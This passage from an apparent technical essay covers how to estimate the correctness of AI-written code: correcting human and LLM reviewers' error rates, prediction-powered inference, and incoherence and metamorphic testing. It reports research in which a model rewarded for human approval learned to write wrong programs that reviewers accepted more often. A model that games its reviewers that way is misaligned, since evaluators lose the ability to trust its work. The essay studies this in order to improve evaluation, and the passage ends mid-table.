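The denominator, 0.23 here, measures how much better the reviewer is than guessing. If it is zero, the reviewer is equally likely to accept right and wrong programs, and no formula can recover the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the same estimator by inverting a matrix of the acceptance and rejection probabilities, which has no inverse when the denominator is zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) rules out this case by requiring the judge to do better than random guessing.

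Dividing by a denominator as small as 0.23 multiplies the standard error by 4.3 and the variance by about 19. With 100 programs, a margin of error of 9 points on the observed rate becomes 38 points on the corrected rate. To get a margin of 5 points when the true rate is 90%, the evaluator would have to read about 5,900 programs, compared with 139 if the labels were perfect.

The correction can also give impossible answers. If this reviewer accepted 41 of 50 programs, the corrected rate would be 135%. Even if all 50 programs were right, the reviewer would accept 41 or more only about one time in eight, so the result may be due to chance, or the assumed error rates may be wrong. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a case in which an automated check found no defects in a batch of an AI agent's conversations. The corrected defect rate was zero or less, although human reviewers had confirmed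 23 defects.

Better reviewers make the correction much cheaper:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | A true rate of 90% appears as | Variance is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.49 | 72% | 18.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 84% | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 87% | 1.4 |

These factors assume that the evaluator knows the error rates exactly. In practice they come from a sample, which adds more uncertainty. In large samples, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

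[*V*(observed) + *t*² × *V*(sensitivity) + (1 − *t*)² × *V*(specificity)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²,

where *t* is the true rate and each *V* is the variance of an estimate. Suppose the evaluator measured the error rates on 100 right programs and 100 wrong ones, and the true rate is 90%. For the reviewer in the first row of the table, uncertainty about the error rates alone gives a margin of 34 points, however many other programs the reviewer reads. For the reviewer in the last row it gives 5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise warns that the correction becomes unstable, and its intervals can widen sharply, when the denominator is small.

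*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include both sources of uncertainty. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs of comments with known answers, its sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity was 91/94. The researchers then repeated the calculation 10,000 times. Each time, they resampled the 82 papers with replacement, drew a new sensitivity and specificity from the range that samples of 70 and 94 pairs would produce, and applied the correction. They took the interval from the spread of the 10,000 results.

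### Planting programs of known status

An evaluator can measure reviewers' error rates by giving them some programs already known to be right or wrong, mixed in with the rest and not identified. The share of right programs that reviewers accept estimates their sensitivity, and the share of wrong programs that they reject estimates their specificity. Measuring a specificity near 50% to within 10 points takes 97 wrong programs. A random sample of 100 programs from a good model might contain only five wrong ones, so the evaluator usually has to collect wrong programs deliberately.

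It is hard to find wrong programs that resemble the model's own mistakes. One can use bugs that somebody has already caught, though those are likely to be the easier ones, or take a correct program and break it. McAleese and colleagues did both and found that the planted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average than the bugs that earlier reviewers had caught. They had deliberately made the planted bugs hard by asking contractors to check that an LLM critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

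Planted faults can also be too simple. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers inserted bugs into the AI-written code that 917 students received, most of them small changes in one place. A reviewer who is good at spotting a bug like a reversed comparison may still miss the snapshot program's fault, because they may not think to ask how colleagues spell "keep".

A third source of faults is a model's own wrong answers to tasks that come with thorough tests. Wen and colleagues used puzzles with an average of 34 tests each, and the test-driven study took its four wrong suggestions per task from GPT-3.5. These faults occur naturally, but the tasks are not typical of work without an automatic check, because someone was able to write tests for them.

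An evaluator can avoid the problem by having a more careful reviewer look again at some of the programs already labelled. Suppose the ordinary reviewer has accepted 717 of 1,000 programs and rejected 283. The careful reviewer checks a random 100 from each group and finds that 93 of the accepted programs and 83 of the rejected ones are right. Weighting each result by the size of its group gives

0.717 × 93% + 0.283 × 83% = 90%.

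This estimate doesn't require assuming error rates on other programs or dividing by 0.23. Its margin is about 4 points. But the first set of labels contains so little information that the careful reviewer could have ignored it, checked 200 programs at random, and achieved the same margin. If the ordinary reviewer had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the margin would fall to 2.5 points, and the first reading would have been worthwhile. In either case, the estimate depends on the careful reviewer's verdicts being correct.

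### Why error rates may not carry over

The correction works only if reviewers make mistakes at the same rates on the new programs as on the programs used to measure those rates. Wen and colleagues found that retraining a model can change the rates. They used reinforcement learning to reward a model when its program passed the two simplest tests for a puzzle, which was meant to imitate how the student reviewers checked programs. On puzzles that both the original and retrained models got wrong, the students accepted 47.9% of the retrained model's programs, compared with 29.6% of the original's.

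The retrained model's wrong programs often passed every test a student wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first one. The retrained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. The students approved the retrained model's programs more often than the original's, by 14.3 percentage points, although hardly any more of them were correct.

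An evaluator who uses error rates measured on an old model won't detect that reviewers accept more wrong programs from a new one. Suppose both models are right 40% of the time, and student reviewers accept 80% of the right programs from each. If they accept 30% of the old model's wrong programs but about 48% of the new model's, the overall acceptance rate rises from 50% to 61%. Correcting the 61% with the old model's error rates gives an estimate that the new model is right 62% of the time, a gain of 22 points that doesn't exist.

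The experiment used ten students and a small model, and the reward was unusually easy to exploit. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correctness instead, its wrong programs misled people far less often. But developers do train models on human approval, so an evaluator comparing two models should measure the reviewers' error rates separately for each model.

Reviewers' error rates also depend on how complex the code is. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed revision, and they accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. A specificity measured on short scripts will therefore probably be too high for long workflows. Labeling the revision as human or AI had no statistically supported effect.

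Other labels can matter. In a study by Butler and colleagues, engineers rated the same code lower in quality, readability and security when it was attributed to a junior engineer rather than a principal one. Ratings on a scale don't show that anyone missed more bugs, but the result is another reason to hide who wrote the code.

Finally, the error rates have to refer to the same unit as the observed rate. The correction formula needs the share of faulty conversation turns that a judge caught, but *Catching One in Five* illustrates it with the share of defect patterns that the judge recognised, about 0.2. The paper therefore presents the result as a rough order of magnitude. For the same reason, an evaluator shouldn't use 0.74 and 0.49, which describe verdicts on single assertions, to correct a company's rate for whole workflows.

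### More reviewers, more time and domain experts

A second reviewer helps less than people might expect. Suppose two reviewers each have a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.49, make their mistakes independently, and accept a program only if both approve it. Their combined specificity rises to 0.74, but their sensitivity falls to 0.55 because either of them can reject a correct program. The denominator in the correction rises only from 0.23 to 0.29. A majority vote of three raises it to 0.32 by accepting more correct programs, but catches slightly fewer wrong ones than a single reviewer would, because each reviewer misses slightly more than half of them.

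Reviewers' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, since there are some faults that almost everyone misses. If each reviewer had a 51% chance of missing any wrong program, two independent reviewers would both miss 26% of them. But suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of catching half of the wrong programs, as with the assertion for `common`, and an 88% chance of catching the other half. Each reviewer still catches 49% overall, but two reviewers both miss 41%. For a fault that only 10% of people notice, a majority vote of three catches it less than 3% of the time.

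McAleese and colleagues saw something similar in ChatGPT's training data, though most of the tasks didn't involve code. When one contractor had rated an answer "flawless", a second contractor found a substantial problem only 6% of the time. Second contractors who also saw a language model's critique found one 24% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critique had identified a problem. Still, a second reader seems to gain more from a different source of information than from repeating the first reader's work.

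Spending more time doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. Kaufman and Murali's participants took 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one, so some wrong verdicts may have been hasty. But accurate comments made people slower without making them more accurate, and Wen and colleagues' students spent slightly longer on the programs that misled them more. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners and found that they looked longer at code labelled as LLM-generated but didn't scan it more thoroughly. The researchers had injected faults but didn't measure how many people found them.

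Domain experts know things about the intended behaviour that a programmer may not, but they can miss faults too. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight AI-written data analyses. The participants saw accurate explanations of the code, not the code itself. Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus. The participants did not consistently find any of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad decisions.

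Most participants didn't notice that an analysis of sales peaks ignored seasonal effects, although marketers know about those. They were better at noticing the AI's errors than its omissions. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. When Virk and Liu set out the AI's method in separate steps for a new group, eight of nine noticed. When they added two alternatives to each step, four of nine noticed, perhaps because the alternatives were too technical.

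Some of the professionals asked for concrete data instead of statistical measures. For the snapshot program, that could be a list of the snapshots it would delete today, with their tags. The administrator could check that list without reading Python.

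## Can a language model do the reading?

A language model can read code faster and more cheaply than a person can. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed patches at its default effort setting. The median review took 39 seconds, and the average cost was about 9 cents.

LLM judges reject correct code, accept wrong code, or do both, at rates that vary widely with the model, the instructions and the code. An evaluator can still use a judge if people label a small random sample of the code and the evaluator uses those labels to correct the judge's overall pass rate.

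### What a judge receives

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, describe a judge's input as a programming task, a response to evaluate, and an instruction to evaluate it. The judge returns a verdict. Evaluators can also give it:

- a reference solution to compare the program with
- a rubric listing what a correct program must do, as Shi and colleagues did for patches
- tools for reading the rest of the project, running the program and writing tests.

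Code that has no automatic check rarely comes with a reference solution. Jiang and colleagues had the judge write its own solution first, but mistakes in that solution may carry over into its judgment of the program. Some code, such as the snapshot program, isn't safe to run. A judge that sees only that program and the request for it can't know that some colleagues type the tag as "Keep". It would learn this from a rubric that mentions capitalization, or from listing the tags in use if it had permission.

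CodeJudgeBench tests whether a language model can pick the right response from a pair. It contains 5,352 pairs, each with one right and one wrong response, so guessing scores 50%. The best of 26 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 82%, while models that didn't reason at length before answering scored below 60%. Swapping the order of the two responses changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. When judges instead scored each response separately from 1 to 5, both got the same score in about half the pairs.

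These judges are now old models. The test also doesn't show how often a judge accepts a wrong program, because every judge was told that one of the two programs was right. Someone evaluating a single program without a reference can't give a judge that hint.

### How the instructions change the verdict

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured both kinds of error. They took more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and showed five models one program at a time. The models couldn't run anything. The shortest prompt asked only whether the program met the requirement. The longest asked for a yes or no, and then, if the answer was no, for an explanation and a corrected program. On the 164 tasks from HumanEval, the longest prompt made every model stricter:

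| Judge | Correct programs rejected, shortest prompt | Correct programs rejected, longest prompt | Wrong programs accepted, shortest prompt | Wrong programs accepted, longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
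| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

The longer prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation. If the models followed that order, their explanations can't have led them to reject the code. The request for a fault and a repair must have made them more likely to find a fault.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs. In 48%, the judge claimed the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. Some rejections may have been reasonable, because a short description can have several readings and the benchmark's solution follows only one.

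They also overturned many false rejections by running the original program and the judge's "corrected" version on the same tests. If both passed and behaved alike, the repair was unnecessary and they counted the program as correct. This cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 55% to 16%, but it relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, which aren't available for code without an oracle.

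Asking for an explanation can help if the explanation comes first. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, had 12 models review modules in Verilog, a language for designing chips, without running them. By default the models gave a verdict and then a reason, and in 15 responses the reason contradicted the verdict. Mahmud then tried two changes on three models that often rejected correct code:

- Moving the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average.
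- Telling the model to trace the logic step by step, with the verdict still first, lowered accuracy by about 1 point.
- Making both changes raised it by 11 to 16 points, depending on the model.

Models that already reasoned at length before answering gained little.

Asking the same judge several times doesn't help much. Mahmud took five answers per module from three models and used the majority verdict, but accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. The five answers were identical for 93% to 94% of the modules, so the judges mostly repeated their mistakes. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 reviews by Claude Opus 5.5, and no verdict changed.

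### How good are the judges of late 2026?

Three studies from November 2026 give very different answers.

Mahmud's test used 114 pairs of modules, each with one correct and one faulty module. The best judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, accepted only 3.5% of the faulty modules and rejected 1.8% of the correct ones. Other models were much too strict. GPT-5.4 rejected 29% of the correct modules, and GPT-4.1 rejected 59%. Together, the 12 models made 325 false rejections and missed 59 faults.

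Shen and colleagues gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 AI-written patches for Django and let them run code. All 90 patches had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but the researchers labelled 55 of them wrong, mostly because they failed the stronger SWE-ABS tests. The models accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones. Raising Opus's effort setting from low to medium cut the share of wrong patches it accepted from 67% to 47%, but raising it to high only cut the share to 45%.

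The worst results come from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), a study by Amazon researchers. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each reviewed 2,180 changes that AI agents had made to Python projects. Half the changes were wrong. The models could write and run tests, but they were right only 53% of the time. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong changes, while three strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. So any of the lenient models would pass a larger share of changes that were all wrong than any of the strict models would of changes that were all correct.

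The choice of model can't explain the whole gap, because both of the first two studies used Claude Haiku 5.5. It missed 3.5% of the faulty hardware modules but accepted at least half of the wrong Django patches. The kind of fault probably matters more. Most of Mahmud's faulty modules came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of models, and failed an ordinary simulation test. The wrong Django patches had already passed one set of tests, and Cuadron and Gupta's agents had submitted their changes as finished, often after testing them. Faults that survive such checks are harder to see. Hardware modules also come with fairly complete specifications, while issue reports are often incomplete.

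A company that uses a good agent to write its workflows should expect the harder kind of fault. It also shouldn't test a judge only on simple planted faults. On 42 designs for which Mahmud had both real faults and faults made by a single automatic edit, the judges missed 5.6% of the real faults and 1.8% of the automatic ones.

Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 assess whether each issue required the behaviour that the failing test checked. It judged that the issue did not require that behaviour for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, and that it clearly did for only 6. No person confirmed these assessments, but if they are right, a reviewer could reasonably have accepted many of the 32. Mahmud found six "faulty" modules that were equivalent to the correct ones and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Before Mahmud removed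 them, they accounted for half of the missed faults.

Cuadron and Gupta's labels have a similar weakness. A language model wrote the requests from hidden tests, and no person reviewed them. A change also counted as wrong if it broke a test from an earlier request. The true false-acceptance rates in the two Python studies are therefore probably lower than the published rates, by an unknown amount.

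Opus may also have recalled how Django's developers fixed some of the issues. Language models that examined its reviews classified 107 of 270 as influenced by such recall. In those 107, Opus accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in the rest. This difference may exist because harder patches prompted more recall. Opus would have no fixes to recall for a company's private code, so its error rates there could be different.

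### Correcting a judge with a human sample

A judge's wrong rejections and wrong acceptances can offset each other in its overall pass rate, just as a human reviewer's can. At medium effort, Opus rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches and accepted 26 of the 55 wrong ones. At those error rates, it would pass 86% of patches if 83% were correct, but 71% if only half were.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the error on a small sample and subtracts it. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) credit the general framework to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. They note that Chaganty and colleagues had proposed an essentially equivalent method in 2018 for automatic measures of text quality.

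Suppose a judge reads 2,000 randomly chosen workflows and passes 72%. People and the judge then separately read another 100 from the same source.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 60 | 14 | 74 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

On the shared sample the judge passed 74 workflows and people passed 62. Its 14 wrong acceptances, less its 2 wrong rejections, give an average excess of 12 points. The estimate is therefore

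72% − 12% = 60%.

The calculation can also start from the human labels. People passed 62% of the shared workflows. The judge passed 74% of these but 72% of the 2,000, so the shared sample was probably slightly easier. Subtracting that 2-point difference from 62% also gives 60%.

The standard error has two parts. For each shared workflow, let *d* be the judge's verdict minus the human one, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. Then *d* is 1 for 14 workflows, −1 for 2, and 0 for the other 84. Its average is 0.12, and its sample variance is (16 − 100 × 0.12²)/99, or 0.147. The judge's pass rate on the 2,000 has a small variance of its own, so

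SE = √(0.147/100 + 0.72 × 0.28/2,000) = 4.0 points.

The 100 human labels alone would give an estimate of 62% with a standard error of 4.9 points. Using the judge as well lowers the standard error to 4.0 points, which would otherwise take (4.9/4.0)² × 100, or about 150, human labels.

The 95% interval is 52% to 68%. Without the correction, the judge's verdicts would have given an interval of 70% to 74%, which is narrow and almost certainly wrong.

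Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample. Having the judge read another 2,000 workflows would lower the standard error only from 4.0 to 3.9 points, but having people read another 100 would lower it to 2.9.

A refinement called PPI++ adds only a fraction of the judge's adjustment to the human rate, and the fraction is smaller when the judge's verdicts are less informative. In this example the best fraction is about 0.7, so the estimate is 62% − 0.7 × 2%, or 60.6%, and the standard error falls to 3.7 points. That is about as precise as using 170 human labels without the judge, instead of 100. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, no standard method can get a more precise estimate from these yes-or-no labels.

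The method works only if the people label a random sample of the same programs. They should record their verdicts before seeing the judge's, to avoid anchoring. A judge's error rates, like a person's, depend on whose code it reads, so each model under evaluation needs its own human sample. Jiang and colleagues found that one judge did much better on code from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than on code from two Gemini models. IBM's workflow study had no human sample, so this method can't correct its 55.2%.

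PPI also corrects only the rate. Human reviewers failed 14 (19%) of the 74 shared workflows that the judge passed. At that rate, about 270 of the 1,440 workflows it passed in the large sample are probably wrong, and PPI doesn't identify which ones.

### How much human reading can a judge save?

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that, if programs are sampled at random, no unbiased method can make *n* human labels worth more than *n*/(1 − ρ²), even if the judge reads an unlimited number of programs. With yes-or-no labels and a judge that does better than guessing,

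ρ² = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (share wrong among rejected programs − share wrong among accepted programs).

In the example this is 0.60 × 0.73, or 0.44, so the 100 human labels can never be worth more than 179.

The main result is that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it is judging. The judge can then at most double the effective number of human labels.

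Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 programs right, and the judge's verdict is right on at most 90 of the 100. The judge then makes at least ten mistakes. If it catches *k* of the ten wrong programs, it misses 10 − *k*, so at least *k* of its mistakes are rejections of correct programs. At least half of the programs it rejects are therefore correct. This means the second factor in the formula can't exceed one half. Since the first can't exceed 1, their product can't exceed one half either.

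The limit of 2 no longer applies when the judge is right more often than the model, which can happen when the model is weak or when checking a program is much easier than writing it. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1, the limit rises to 2/ε. In the worked example, the judge is right on 84 workflows and the model on 62, so the limit is about 4.8. The actual ceiling is still only 1.79, so the judge saves less than half the labels despite being more accurate than the model.

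The table applies the exact formula to judges from the November studies. The shares of correct programs are assumptions, except the share for Django patches that pass the ordinary tests. Shen and colleagues estimate from SWE-ABS results that about 83% of those patches are correct.

| Judge | Correct programs | Judge is right | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 on hardware modules | 90% | 98% | 528 |
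| The worked example | 62% | 84% | 179 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium) on Django patches | 83% | 87% | 136 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium) on Django patches | 95% | 92% | 116 |

Only the last row meets the condition for the factor-of-two limit. In that row, plain PPI would do harm, because the judge's disagreements with people would add so much noise that 100 human labels would be only as informative as about 62 used without the judge. The evaluator should use PPI++ or ignore the judge. The first row shows how much human labeling a very good judge could save, but only on code like Mahmud's.

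Dorner and colleagues also tested the limit using multiple-choice questions and chat responses. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The proof assumes uniform sampling, but stratified sampling rarely did much better in their experiments.

A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. If 95% of programs are correct, a judge that passes everything is right 95% of the time but provides no information. A judge with high agreement can also rank models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, to grade Claude Sonnet and a series of invented models that each corrected more of Claude's mistakes. The better models ranked lower because GPT-4 marked corrections as errors wherever it had made the same mistake as Claude.

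### Correcting by error rates instead

An evaluator could use the same 100 shared labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and put them into Rogan and Gladen's formula. The sensitivity is 60/62, or 0.97, and the specificity is 24/38, or 0.63. The corrected rate is

(0.72 + 0.63 − 1)/(0.97 + 0.63 − 1) = 59%.

This is close to the PPI estimate, but its standard error is about 6 points, worse than the 4.9 points from the human labels alone. The formula uses the human labels only to measure the judge's accuracy. It does not use the 62% pass rate that people gave a random sample, which is direct evidence about the overall rate, and it magnifies the remaining noise by dividing by 0.6.

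*Efficient Inference* proves that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate for any imperfect judge that beats guessing. The researchers also compared the methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbots, using two LLM judges and human labels for a tenth of the data. The 90% intervals had an average width of 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI, and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++ and two closely related methods.

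An interval 0.96 wide covers nearly every possible answer. The other results are also poor, because the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide by the ordinary formula. The judges therefore added no precision, and most of them were only slightly better than guessing.

Rogan and Gladen's formula is still useful when the labelled programs aren't a random sample, for example when the evaluator has planted known faults. PPI would give the wrong answer there, because its estimate of the judge's excess depends on the mix of right and wrong programs. The formula allows for a different mix, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled and unlabelled programs.

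### Errors in the human labels

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth, so PPI estimates the share of programs that the same people would pass if they read them all.

For example, people with the error rates that Kaufman and Murali measured would pass about 72% of programs when 90% are right. A perfect judge would pass 90%, but PPI would treat the 18-point difference as the judge's error and lower the estimate to 72%.

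The disagreements are a good place to look for human mistakes. A more careful reviewer could reread all 16 in the worked example in an afternoon. But Shen and colleagues warn that rechecking only the disagreements makes the judge look more accurate than it is, because labels can then change only in the judge's favour. They rechecked all 90 of their labels and changed 11, in both directions. An evaluator who can't recheck every label should at least also reread a random sample of the agreements.

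The correction also can't detect a mistake that people and the judge both make. If both pass the snapshot program, *d* is zero because their verdicts agree, and the program counts as correct in both the human and judge rates.

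## Can correctness be estimated without any reviewer?

Every correction in the last section needs people to label a random sample. Some methods run the program instead. An evaluator can compare the program's output with that of another program written for the same request, compare its outputs on two related inputs, or ask a language model whether an output fits the request. These methods find faults with little effort, but none produces a trustworthy correctness rate by itself.

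### Disagreement as evidence of error

Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, a second program for the same job, used to be expensive, but a language model can write one for a few cents. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to define a measure called incoherence. Incoherence, *I*, is the probability that two programs randomly sampled for the same request give different outputs when run on the same random input.

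Let *E* be the probability that a sampled program gives the wrong output on a random input. If two programs differ on an input that has one right output, at least one of them is wrong. Therefore

*I* ≤ P(first wrong) + P(second wrong) = 2*E*, so *E* ≥ *I*/2.

If two programs disagree 30% of the time, the model's programs are wrong at least 15% of the time.

The bound holds only if each input has exactly one right output and each program always gives the same output for the same input. Both programs must also come from the same model with the same settings, so that they share one error rate. With two different models, *I*/2 is a lower bound on the average of their error rates.

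The true error rate can be far above the bound. Suppose a model writes ten programs, and the evaluator repeatedly picks two at random, possibly the same one twice, and compares their outputs on one input:

| The ten outputs | Disagreement | Lower bound on error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 right, 3 wrong in the same way | 42% | 21% | 30% |
| 3 right, 7 wrong in the same way | 42% | 21% | 70% |
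| All wrong in the same way | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Incoherence can therefore show that a model is too unreliable to use, but not that it is reliable enough. If 299 comparisons of freshly sampled programs find no disagreement, the evaluator can be 95% confident that *I* is below 1%, but this puts no upper limit on *E*.

### Sixteen models on short Python tasks

Valentin and colleagues tested the measure on 16 models and two benchmarks of short Python tasks, HumanEval (164 tasks) and MBPP (426). Each model wrote ten programs per task. They generated 1,000 inputs by altering the benchmark's test inputs, and compared a random pair of programs on each input. They also compared the programs with the benchmark's reference solution to measure the true error.

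According to the abstract, the method identifies about two thirds of incorrect programs, but that figure is a share of tasks, not programs. Among tasks where at least one of a model's ten programs was wrong, the programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval, averaged over the models. Disagreement shows that at least one program is wrong, but not which one.

The paper also reports no false positives. This is because the researchers counted every departure from the reference as an error, so whenever two programs disagreed, at least one had to count as wrong. In practice, an ambiguous request can still cause false alarms.

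Results for individual models appear in the extended version of the paper (2025). These are for HumanEval:

| Model | Mean error | Mean incoherence | Faulty tasks detected | Mean error on tasks with no disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 19.5% | 92% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 4.8% | 70% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | 7.2% | 3.6% | 75% | 1.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 0.7% | 30% | 6.0% |
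| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 0.8% | 28% | 5.3% |

Agreement between programs was good evidence of correctness for Llama but almost none for Claude 4 Opus, whose programs were wrong about as often on tasks where they agreed as on all tasks. The lower bound on Opus's error is about 0.3%, roughly a nineteenth of its measured error. The measured error may be somewhat too high, since the altered inputs could include cases for which the description defines no answer. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, but a newer model that writes consistent code could cause the same problem.

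Sampling more programs per task helps, but with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o on MBPP, sampling two programs per task detected 40% of the faulty tasks, ten detected 72%, and fifty detected 81%. Raising the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, from 0.2 to 1 increased detection from 54% to 81%. Using 10,000 inputs instead of 100 added only about six percentage points.

Valentin and colleagues also ranked the 16 models, once by the share of tasks with any disagreement and once by the share with any error. The rank correlation was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, where 1 means the same order. They conclude that incoherence can reliably replace evaluation against reference solutions.

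That conclusion is too strong for code of unknown quality. The models ranged from very small to leading ones, which makes a rough ranking easy to recover. A model can also rank higher by being consistently wrong. In IBM's workflow study, gpt-oss-120b often produced a stub that did nothing. Two such stubs agree on every input, so a model that produced only stubs would rank first.

### Snapshots that every version deletes

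Suppose an administrator's assistant writes ten versions of the snapshot program, and all ten look for the lowercase tag "keep". They all delete the snapshots tagged "Keep", and their incoherence is zero. If one version ignored capitalization, comparing the versions could expose the difference, but only if the test data included a snapshot tagged "Keep".

Correct programs can also produce different outputs. One version might email the number of deleted snapshots, and another might email a list of them. The administrator asked only for a report, so both are acceptable, but the emails never match. The evaluator should compare only what the request specifies, which here is mainly the set of deleted snapshots.

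Even that set can vary between versions for a good reason. One version might read "keep" as a tag's key, and another as its value. Their disagreement gives the administrator a specific question to answer, though it doesn't show which version is wrong.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Comparing programs from different models may not avoid shared mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programs by 27 programmers failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In the new experiment, coding agents wrote the programs, using 23 models and three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed a screening test each ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if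 failures were independent.

Most of the faulty programs shared one geometric mistake. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but these programs report that the points don't.

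The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. A majority vote of three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for one program to 131.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models on 224 contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They took programs that passed three basic tests and compared those that failed other tests. On average, 65.9% of pairs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than expected by chance, and 71.8% did so on edge cases. Failures overlapped most between programs from the same model. They also read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that even those failing different tests often had the same fault.

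These figures overstate how many errors a comparison would miss, because two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. The calculation also treats all tests of a given type as equally hard. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) describes an older mathematical model in which separately written programs fail together simply because some inputs are hard for everyone, just as some faults are missed by most reviewers.

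A more direct measure is how often two wrong answers are wrong in the same way. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured this for formal specifications that language models wrote from programming tasks. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time on HumanEval+ and 10.1% on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. Writing the two in deliberately different formal languages reduced these rates to 21.9% and 5.7%. The rates may differ for programs, but these results suggest that comparing two answers exposes most cases where both are wrong and misses a substantial minority.

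It is unclear whether better models share more mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures. In the multiple-choice study, models from the same developer also shared more errors, so a second program should come from a different developer's model if possible.

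### Relations that outputs must satisfy

Metamorphic testing, proposed by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu in 1998, needs only one program. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, and checks for that effect without knowing the right output for either input. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives the example that a number and its negative must have the same square. A program that returned the number's absolute value instead of its square would also satisfy this relation.

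For the snapshot program, one relation is that raising the age limit from 30 to 60 days must never add a snapshot to the list of deletions. Suppose the account holds three snapshots:

| Snapshot | Age | Tag | 30-day limit | 60-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
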